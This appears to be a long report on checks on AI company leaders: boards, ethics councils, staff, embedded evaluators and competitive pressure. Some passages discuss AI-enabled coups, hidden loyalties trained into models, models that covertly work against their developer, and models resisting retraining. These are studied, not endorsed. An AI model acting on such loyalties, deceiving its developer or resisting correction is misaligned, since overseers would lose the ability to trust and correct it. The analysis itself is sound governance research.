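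Some evidence supports this. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, by the finance scholars Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, compared companies with unequal voting rights to similar companies with equal ones. Those with unequal rights tended to start out with higher valuations, but the advantage disappeared roughly six to nine years after listing. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, reported that seven or more years after listing, companies with permanent unequal voting rights traded at a significant discount to those whose unequal rights had an expiry date.

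A likely explanation is that a founder's knowledge is most valuable while the company is young. Later the business changes, and the founder often owns less of it and so loses less when a decision goes badly. But founders who accept an expiry date may differ from those who refuse one, so Jackson's comparison cannot show that the date itself made the companies more valuable. Meta is a large exception, as its share price has risen more than 1,700% since it listed in 2012.

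SpaceX is also hard to place on this timeline. It listed only in June 2026, which would put it in the years when founder control seems to do the most good, but Musk had already been running it for 24 years. Share prices are a poor guide to safety in any case, because they leave out most of the harm to outsiders.

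## Can a council without a vote restrain a leader?

A council without a vote can restrain a leader on small matters, and occasionally it can make a larger plan too embarrassing to pursue. Google and Meta, where a few people hold most of the shareholder votes, have both set up such councils, and so has Axon, which makes Taser stun guns. None of these councils can elect a director or dismiss anyone.

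An advisory council can only give its opinion. A case board, such as Meta's Oversight Board, makes binding rulings on individual disputes. An internal approval body, such as the forum that clears new models at Google DeepMind, has to agree before a launch, but it is part of the company, and management can abolish it.

| | Advisory council | Case board | Internal approval body |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it sees | Whatever the company chooses to show it | A disputed decision and the company's answers to questions about it | The company's own tests and risk assessments |
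| When the company consults it | When the company wants advice | After the company has decided | Before a launch |
| What happens if the company ignores it | Members can complain in public or resign | The company breaks a contract | Outsiders may never find out |

### Advice at Google and Axon

On March 26, 2019, Google's chief legal officer, Kent Walker, announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to review the company's projects and plans (MIT Technology Review, *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy*, 2019). Its eight members included a privacy economist, a philosopher and a former US deputy secretary of state. Google planned for them to meet four times that year to discuss difficult subjects such as facial recognition, and planned to publish a summary (Google, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, 2019). In the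 announcement, Google did not commit to showing the council any particular project or to waiting for its advice.

The council lasted nine days. More than 2,300 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, over her past comments about LGBTQ people and immigrants, according to Business Standard's *Google's AI board dissolved within a week of birth*. James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Appointing a drone company's chief executive also revived worries about military uses of AI, as Inquirer's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019) reports. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy economist, resigned. On April 4 Google ended the council, which had probably not yet met, and said it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

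Axon's AI ethics board had a better start. It ran for three years, and its members believed they had helped persuade Axon to keep facial recognition out of its products and to withdraw a tool for collecting social media data. Axon also showed the board some products at an early stage. In spring 2022, Axon asked the board about a small pilot of a Taser-armed drone, for use only where a police officer might otherwise fire a gun. The board voted 8–4 against the pilot, set out the controls it would want if Axon went ahead anyway, and began writing a public report.

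A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a far more ambitious plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places, with live surveillance cameras around them. The board had pleaded with the company to hold back. Nine of the 12 or so members resigned, writing in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them. They had known from the start that they were "advisory only", and had stayed on when Axon rejected their advice before.

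### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board can overrule Mark Zuckerberg, but mostly on individual posts. When the company, then called Facebook, finalized the charter in 2019, Zuckerberg said the board's decisions would be binding even if he disagreed, according to Space Mart's *Zuckerberg* (2019). Users who have lost an appeal to Meta can take their case to the board, and Meta refers some difficult cases itself. In a 2026 case listed in its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, the board ordered Meta to remove an AI-generated video that bullied a young Muslim woman.

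Meta has followed its Oversight Board's case rulings, according to the board's own five-year review as summarized in Particle.news' *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years*. The board would have little reason to hide a refusal, so this is probably right. But Meta gives up almost nothing by obeying a ruling on one post, and doing so makes it look accountable.

The Oversight Board also recommends changes to Meta's rules, which would affect many more people, but Meta is free to decline. The board had made 317 recommendations by the time of its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Meta had implemented, was working on or said it was already following 74% of them. The figure overstates the board's influence, because a recommendation that Meta was already following changed nothing.

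According to Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026), Meta had answered 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. The report's appendix, which gives Meta's status for 89 of them, lists only 21 as complete, 49 as in progress, 17 as long-term and two as getting no further updates. These numbers are not comparable with the 74%, since the appendix presumably leaves out most of the recommendations Meta had dealt with earlier, but they show that many recommendations can be classed as "in progress". In December 2025 the board admitted to frustrations, according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*.

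The board has had much less say over Meta's strategy. In January 2025 Zuckerberg began to dismantle Meta's American fact-checking program and relaxed the company's rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. Three months later the board criticized Meta for acting "hastily" and made 17 recommendations, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025), but the board could not reverse the policy.

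Meta asked its Oversight Board for an opinion on taking Community Notes, the system in which users add context to posts, to other countries. In March 2026 the board's review suggested that the notes were not an effective substitute for fact-checkers, according to *Meta Gets Called Out by Its Own Oversight Board* (2026), a news item carried by finanzen.at. By September Meta was planning to test the notes in 16 Latin American countries, and the board warned Meta again, according to the German report *Meta* (2026). A test is more cautious than a full launch, so the board's advice may have had some effect.

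Meta can also let the board run out of money. It pays for the board through a trust meant to keep the company at a distance, but Meta appoints the trustees. In 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for three years, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. In spring 2026 it considered abandoning the board, according to Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board*. It then committed another $13 million to keep the board going through 2028. If that money has to cover a full extra year, the board will have less than half its former budget for that year unless the trust has savings.

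An AI company could copy Meta's Oversight Board, but its board would have to rule before a model was released. Meta can restore a wrongly deleted post after the board rules, but a ruling against a model's release would come too late if criminals had already used the model, or if anyone could download it and keep a copy.

### Google DeepMind's internal councils

Google DeepMind has reviewers who can act before a release. Its Responsibility and Safety Council checks research and projects against Google's AI principles and advises the teams behind them. The laboratory's chief operating officer and a vice president co-chair the council, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. A separate AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, studies extreme risks and recommends safety measures (Google DeepMind, 2025).

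Google's AGI Futures Council does not seem to have the final say on a launch. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes it as a group of senior managers and Alphabet directors that makes recommendations to the board and management, while Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum has the power to approve models. The council's members have authority in their other jobs, so their advice may carry more weight than an outsider's, but they are also the people an independent council would be meant to question.

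Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for staff to develop safeguards, test them and assess the remaining risk when a model reaches one of the framework's danger thresholds. At the higher thresholds, they must also write a safety case, an argument with evidence that the model is safe enough. Google may then release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The same rule applies to high-risk uses inside the company if the danger is that the model could escape human control or greatly speed up AI research.

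The framework does not name this governance function, though the Launch Review forum is the obvious candidate. Its governance section is a single paragraph. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a post by a member of the research institute GovAI, criticizes the framework for not explaining who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the head of the laboratory or Google's chief executive could overrule a decision to block a release. The position of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is clearer because it belongs to the nonprofit's board and can bind the company.

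These internal bodies have the best access to information of the councils discussed here, because they can talk to the engineers and see a model before the public does. But that access is of limited help to reviewers whose bosses want the launch. Managers can also sometimes bypass them, as Mira Murati's testimony about OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board suggests. There is no public record of the Launch Review forum refusing a release.

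### Designing a stronger council

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out the choices an AI company faces if it wants such a board to reduce risk. The first is the board's responsibilities, which could include reviewing releases, advising the directors and protecting whistleblowers. The other choices determine whether the board can carry out those responsibilities.

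The board's legal form affects both its independence and how much it knows. A board that is a separate organization can sign a contract that binds the company, and its members do not depend on managers for promotion. But it relies on what the company shares, and the company may hide a problem in a long document. A committee of employees will find out more, but managers can disband it. One compromise is to let some members of an outside board attend the company's research meetings.

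The choice of members matters most at the start, as Google discovered. Meta used a special committee to choose its board's first members, which gives more time for vetting. Schuett and colleagues think the board should then choose its own new members, and that nobody should be able to remove a member for a decision they made. These rules would also protect a stubborn board, so Schuett and colleagues raise the possibility of a central organization to oversee such boards.

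A high voting threshold can make a board timid. Axon's board voted 8–4 against the drone pilot, a 66.7% majority that would have fallen just short of a 67% threshold. A board also needs the power to call its own emergency meetings, since otherwise a company could announce a product and consult the board the following month.

Resources limit how closely members can examine a company's work. Axon's board met officially twice a year, and each member received $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. Members of Meta's board reportedly earned six-figure salaries for part-time work, and the board had a budget of about $20 million a year when the paper came out. Two meetings a year might be enough to discuss the ethics of a drone, but not to check the safety case for a frontier model, particularly when several models come out between meetings.

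The power to make binding decisions is the hardest thing for an ethics board to obtain. In 2023 only Meta's ethics board had this power, and Schuett and colleagues expected many companies to oppose granting it. Even if a contract makes the board's decisions binding, the company can still break it and launch, and the worst legal consequence is liability. In a hypothetical case where the penalty is $100 million and the launch is worth $1 billion, a company that cares only about money will launch and pay. Their paper briefly suggests a stronger option, letting the ethics board appoint one or more of the company's directors. The board would then no longer be a council without a vote, and would start to resemble Anthropic's trust.

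### Is public resignation a real sanction?

Axon provides the best evidence that a council without a vote can restrain a leader. In the days after announcing the Taser drone, Smith told the Associated Press that he was pressing ahead with it, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. By Monday, June 6, nine members of the ethics board had resigned and Axon had paused development.

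It is less clear that the resignations caused the pause. Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) presents the pause as Axon's response to the resignations, while Al-Sibai reports in Futurism that Axon was already pulling the plan and that this did not satisfy the members. Smith may have known that they were about to leave, or he may have been reacting to the wider uproar. The board's vote before the resignations did at least help the critics, because it let the public learn that Axon's own advisers had opposed even a small pilot.

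The effect did not last long. Later in 2022 Axon set up an Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products. The company later bought a maker of military drones, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). By then the nine members who had resigned could no longer see what Axon was planning, which they had considered one of the most valuable parts of the job. Members can resign only once, so threatening to resign is usually more useful than resigning.

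Google's council shows how little a resignation can achieve when the company does not need the council. Acquisti resigned, saying the council was not the "right forum" for the work, Mobile World Live reports. His departure added to the bad publicity, but he was objecting to the council itself, not to a project that Google could cancel. Google ended the embarrassment by dissolving the council, and there is no sign that it gave up a product.

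The sanction would probably be weaker still against a frontier AI company that wanted to release its main model. Axon could pause a speculative drone and keep selling its other products, but an AI company might lose billions by holding back the model its business depends on. A week of bad headlines would hurt it much less. Advisers might still win a delay by resigning over a specific danger they could describe publicly, especially if customers or regulators took it seriously. But they would first have to know about the danger, and Google now leaves the review of its models mostly to insiders.

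## Can staff, outside evaluators or the AI itself restrain a leader?

Staff can restrain a leader if enough of them are willing to quit or speak out, but their pay often gives them reasons to stay and keep quiet. Outside evaluators can publish what they find but cannot stop a release. An AI model can refuse an order, but only for as long as its developer trains it to.

A chief executive cannot build a frontier model alone, and cannot keep a dangerous shortcut secret unless everyone who knows about it stays quiet. Anyone who can withhold their work or reveal what they know therefore has some power over the executive, even without a board seat or any authority under the company's charter.

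### How pay and contracts weaken the staff

AI companies pay many employees partly in stock that vests, or becomes fully theirs, only after they have stayed for a certain time. Employees who quit before then give up their unvested stock. Persuading the company to hold back a lucrative model may also reduce the value of everyone's stock, including their own.

Confidentiality terms can put vested stock at risk too. From at least 2019, OpenAI let departing employees keep their vested equity, often most of what they had earned, only if they promised never to criticize the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and took the details to a journalist. OpenAI dropped the practice in May 2024, after the story came out.

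Even without such terms, a person who quits alone bears all the consequences and seldom changes much. OpenAI's staff overcame this problem in 2023 by threatening to leave together, but they wanted their chief executive reinstated, and Microsoft had offered to hire them all.

A later appeal for caution drew far less support. In July 2026, AI researchers and executives signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that society may need the option of buying time to deal with AI's risks. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, counted 1,386 signers and guessed that they made up 8–10% of all employees at frontier companies. According to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist were among them. The signers wanted the government to act and did not threaten to quit,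 so the statement put little pressure on any company's leader.

### Who left in 2026, and why

Several people resigned publicly during the year. In February, Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but did not specify why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. The same week, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put ads in ChatGPT, Tech Brew (2026) reported.

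Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September reached many more people. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives", in a post that drew more than 125 million views. He left Anthropic after four months, and none of his stock would have vested until six, so he had no financial reason to exaggerate how powerful its models were. His warning was about what Anthropic might do under more pressure. He said he had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

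Coxon thought Anthropic's efforts were sincere, but that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic's side was close to his. According to Insider.gr, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said the company was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not on track to find one. If a senior employee can say this and keep his job, Anthropic evidently tolerates some dissent, though tolerating dissent is much easier than acting on it.

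David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's major launches, left the company that autumn. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he wrote that OpenAI was sprinting from one launch to the next and not taking enough care. He wanted AI companies to learn from safety experts in other fields, and to develop a better science of how models behave unobserved before building much more capable ones. OpenAI replied that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. OpenAI had both paused training and held back models that summer and autumn, which shows that it does sometimes slow down but doesn't address Robinson's complaint about its culture.

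Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his repeated warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety groups, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* reports that he denied the accusation.

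OpenAI's research leaders wrote that firing the three safety researchers had nothing to do with their raising safety concerns. They said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. They added that they generally keep employment matters private. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces their note.

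Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI may have good legal reasons for withholding the details, and the researchers have an obvious interest in their own version. OpenAI had already dismissed two other researchers over alleged leaks in 2024, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, says he was really dismissed for taking security concerns to the board.

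The effect on the remaining staff is much the same whoever is right. If Korbak did cross a line, OpenAI has not publicly shown where it was, so cautious colleagues will avoid anything close to it. In a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three asked for clear rules on working with outside safety groups. OpenAI told its staff that it "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations, but Mowshowitz points out that it would have said this whether or not it meant it.

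### What SB 53 protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier AI companies who report dangers, if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not use a contract to stop these employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or retaliate against them if they do. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law also protects employees who report that the company has violated SB 53.

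California already protected workers who reported lawbreaking. SB 53 also protects employees who report some dangers that are legal. As under the older law, once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A large developer must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with its directors every quarter, so the board could learn things its chief executive has not told it.

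SB 53's protection depends on who receives the report. The law lists California's attorney general, federal authorities, people with authority over the employee, and certain colleagues with the power to investigate or fix the problem, but not evaluators, journalists or the public. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak for what he told METR, the law probably would not protect him. It might if he could show that his warnings to managers contributed to his dismissal and concerned a danger serious enough to qualify.

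Companies also have some influence over what counts as a violation, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet this requirement, which Not For Private Gain describes as a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. The new framework largely covers models released outside the company, so an employee who reported that OpenAI had broken the Preparedness Framework during internal testing might have to show a catastrophic danger to be protected.

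### Evaluators who work inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside researcher who works within an AI company and can see some of its internal systems. In September 2026 Amodei said such evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and Altman promised them "employee-like access". But as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* in The Indian Express. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

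Anthropic announced its terms with METR on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with tools like those of Anthropic's own risk staff, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance |
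| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior by models in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards success at tasks | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, speaking to staff whom OpenAI selects | As for METR, and OpenAI must confirm what staff say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
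| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | As for METR, and no results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | It will publish lessons, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Suppose an engineer tells an evaluator over lunch that a team switched off a monitor to meet a deadline. At Anthropic, METR could investigate and publish the story, subject to the narrow redactions. It could also say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. At OpenAI, if the engineer was not on the approved list, Apollo's staff would have to bring OpenAI into the conversation before it became substantive,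 according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). They could then publish the story only if OpenAI confirmed it or they found their own proof. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, they could disclose the refusal. An engineer who remembered Korbak's dismissal might not tell the evaluator at all.

OpenAI's terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI and Transluce have already agreed on plans for a fuller assessment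 in early 2027. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four projects sets out to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

Delay is harder to judge than redaction. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September principles for assessors included time to fix problems before publication. A delay is sensible when a report would show criminals how to exploit a flaw. But if the model comes out before the report does, the public learns of the danger too late to object.

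Anthropic's terms for METR are the best of these, but it does not offer them to every evaluator. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, and admits the comparison is imperfect. Anthropic invited METR and could presumably stop inviting it, whereas a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners.

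This dependence could affect what evaluators write. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines an evaluator who receives a lucrative job offer from the company he is evaluating and fears that he would lose both the job and future access if his report were harsh. He criticizes the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, for a standard that does not cover pending job offers. In its own open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the forum asks that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the companies and take no payment that depends on their findings. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, but it is harder for an evaluator to give up the hope of being invited back than to refuse payment.

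Evaluators also need enough time. Two METR researchers and a colleague from another nonprofit had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), an article in Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI. The three had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which often missed key details or were overconfident.

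Embedded evaluators cannot halt a release, but they might help those who can, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce will give the committee all its findings, unredacted, and can take disputes over access directly to it. Because the committee relies heavily on reports from Altman's employees, an outside account could be more useful to it than to the public.

Outside review may soon spread to companies that have no such committee. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, Reuters reported on December 3. The agreement carries out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum requirements for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies will hire auditors before they know exactly what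 standards the auditors will apply. The internal teams will also work for the executives they are supposed to restrain. But at Meta and SpaceX, where the directors can do little against the founder, even an auditor without a veto would add some outside scrutiny.

### What happens if AI can replace the staff

People who seize power have always needed soldiers to follow their orders and officials to administer the country, and these helpers sometimes refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this need. If AI systems could do the helpers' work and were loyal to one person, that person could seize power without human help.

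Davidson and colleagues describe several routes to this outcome. A leader could openly replace people with obedient AI systems. A developer could train a hidden loyalty into its models, and those models might pass it on if they helped build the next generation. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and gain an advantage in planning, persuasion or cyberattacks that nobody outside the group could match.

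A company's leader could use the same methods against the company's own checks. Suppose an AI company has 1,000 employees and needs 700 of them to keep its research going. A walkout stops the work if more than 300 people leave. If AI takes over a fraction *a* of the work, the company needs only 700(1 − *a*) people, so more than 300 + 700*a* must leave to stop it. With half the work automated, more than 650 people would have to leave, and with 90% automated, more than 930. With fewer employees, there would also be fewer people who could notice a dangerous plan and report it.

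The example wrongly treats employees as interchangeable. A few people who control access to the company's computers might still be able to stop a project after everyone else has become dispensable. The company also depends on chip suppliers, electricity providers and customers, who can refuse to deal with it. Automation therefore weakens the staff's power gradually, and most in research and software, where frontier companies already use AI heavily.

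### Can a model refuse its own developer?

Davidson and colleagues propose training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks. Anthropic takes a similar approach in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which describes the character and values it wants its models to have. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed. Claude should refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if Anthropic asks. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining it by a fair process, whether the power is still subject to courts, elections or other checks, and whether the person is acting openly.

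If the training works, a leader who replaced reluctant employees with copies of Claude would get the same refusal from every copy. Claude would also have no company stock to lose by refusing.

A leader could get around a model trained to refuse to help with coups by dividing a plan into tasks that each look harmless, or by lying about its purpose. Many struggles for control of a company are also lawful. Musk's 2017 board plan and the special share held by Anthropic's founders relied on contracts and votes, and such a model would probably have helped to draft either. It would be a better safeguard against a blatant seizure of power than against a chief executive who slowly weakens a safety committee.

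A more basic objection is that the developer controls the training. Anthropic wrote the constitution and can rewrite it. The constitution covers only general-use Claude models, and Anthropic also has specialized models that do not fully fit it. A leader could order a version that never refuses, or one that obeys only the leader.

Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the model may withdraw its help if the company engages in extreme misconduct, but it should not deceive anyone, sabotage work or resist retraining. Anthropic reasons that nobody can yet verify whether a model's values are good, and that a model with bad values would be very dangerous if it resisted correction. This is a sensible precaution, but it means a determined developer can retrain the model to stop refusing.

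Retraining still takes time, and for now engineers would have to prepare the data and run the training. Any of them could refuse or report it. As AI does more of this work, fewer people will be in a position to object. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to publish the rules their models follow and outsiders to check the models for secret loyalties. OpenAI's current evaluators have a different job. Apollo will look for models that covertly work against their developer's intentions, and a model secretly loyal to the developer's chief executive might pass.

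## How does competition weaken these checks?

Competition makes using a check more damaging to the company. If a board delays a model, customers, researchers and investors can move to a rival that did not delay, and the directors know this before they vote. Companies have also loosened their own safety rules in advance, partly because they expect rivals not to follow similar rules.

### The race model

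*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this pressure. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

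Each team in the race has a capability equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. When *µ* is high, capability matters a lot and a team gains little by skimping on safety. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. A team scores 1 for its own success, 0 for a disaster and 1 − *e* for a rival's success, so at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

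Suppose there are two teams, *µ* and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose total safety, each has a 50% chance of winning and there is no risk of disaster. But if one team lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%, and its chance of winning without a disaster rises to about 54%. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep cutting until they reach 0.5. This is a Nash equilibrium, because a team that moved alone to either 0.4 or 0.6 would reduce its chance of a safe win from 25% to about 24%. Each team's chance of a safe win is now half what it was under total safety, and the risk of disaster is 50%.

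With *n* teams that know nothing about capabilities, each chooses *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or total safety if that comes to more than 1. Five teams would therefore choose 0.2. A team with more rivals will probably lose anyway, so it puts less at stake by taking risks. The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster when *µ* is 1:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
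|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak will gamble and a leader that sees a rival close behind will cut corners to stay ahead. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. More teams usually add to the danger too, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, more teams can reduce the danger because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that gambled.

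AI companies sell their models and publish test scores, so they know a good deal about each other's capabilities. This is worrying if Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race is right, but it is not a reason to keep safety practices secret, since publishing them could build trust and reduce enmity. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and merging teams.

The percentages are not forecasts. The model has a single race with a single winner, while real companies release one AI system after another and can learn from accidents. It also treats each team as one person, with no board to disagree with its chief executive. But it does show that if a cautious director gets her company to take more care than its rivals, the company becomes more likely to lose the race.

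### Amoral drift

A company can also drift from a costly purpose even when most of its shareholders support it. Economists Hart and Zingales call this amoral drift in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017). In their example, a company can make $100 without polluting, or $150 while causing $60 worth of damage. Shareholders who care enough about the damage would vote for the clean method.

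Now suppose a buyer who cares only about money offers $120 for the whole company and warns that anyone who refuses to sell will get less later. Each small shareholder reasons that their decision will not change the outcome, and sells. The buyer then switches the company to the dirty method and makes a $30 profit. A well-meaning buyer could not profit by doing the reverse, because they would have to pay $150 for a company that would earn only $100 once cleaned up.

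Hart and Zingales acknowledge that American law now makes this kind of takeover difficult. They think drift may continue because many directors wrongly believe they have a duty to maximize the share price. A hostile buyer could not take control of Anthropic, Meta or SpaceX, because special shares give that control to others, so any drift there must have a different cause.

Roberto Tallarita, a law professor, applied the idea to AI after OpenAI's board failed to remove Altman. His *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) drew five lessons from the episode. According to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), one was that a company serious about its social purpose must constrain both its investors and its executives, and another was that even a creative structure will struggle to contain the profit motive.

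*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, attributes the weakening of these checks to "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers with large stakes in a company's future profits. This explanation fits AI companies better than takeovers do, because OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from shareholders but gave these groups such stakes. In 2023, OpenAI's staff and Microsoft got Altman reinstated even though they had no power to vote out directors.

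Anthropic's suppliers have since acquired a bigger stake in its growth. The company has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and can't cancel most of the contracts, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. About half the money will go to Google and Amazon, which also own Anthropic stock. If the trust's directors halted a major model, Anthropic would still owe most of this money. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, enough to afford a temporary pause but not an indefinite one.

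Hart and Zingales show that competition can weaken the incentive to make the dirty choice. If competition drives prices low enough, the dirty method earns little, so shareholders give up less by voting against it. Frontier AI companies are far from that point, because investors are paying for the prospect of enormous profits.

### Five ways to weaken a check

A company under this pressure seldom needs to abolish a check. It can keep the body or the rule and make it less effective.

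| How the check weakens | What remains on paper | A case from AI |
|---|---|---|
| The company amends the rules | A policy with weaker promises | Anthropic's 2026 revision of its safety policy |
| Leaders read the rules narrowly | The body's full powers | Taylor's testimony that OpenAI's nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" |
| The body lacks staff or information | Its right to oversee the company | OpenAI's release of ChatGPT without, by one director's account, telling the board |
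| Sympathetic members take the seats | The same seats and votes | The replacement of OpenAI's safety-focused directors after 2023 |
| Managers bypass the body | The review procedure | Murati's testimony that Altman wrongly told her a model could skip review |

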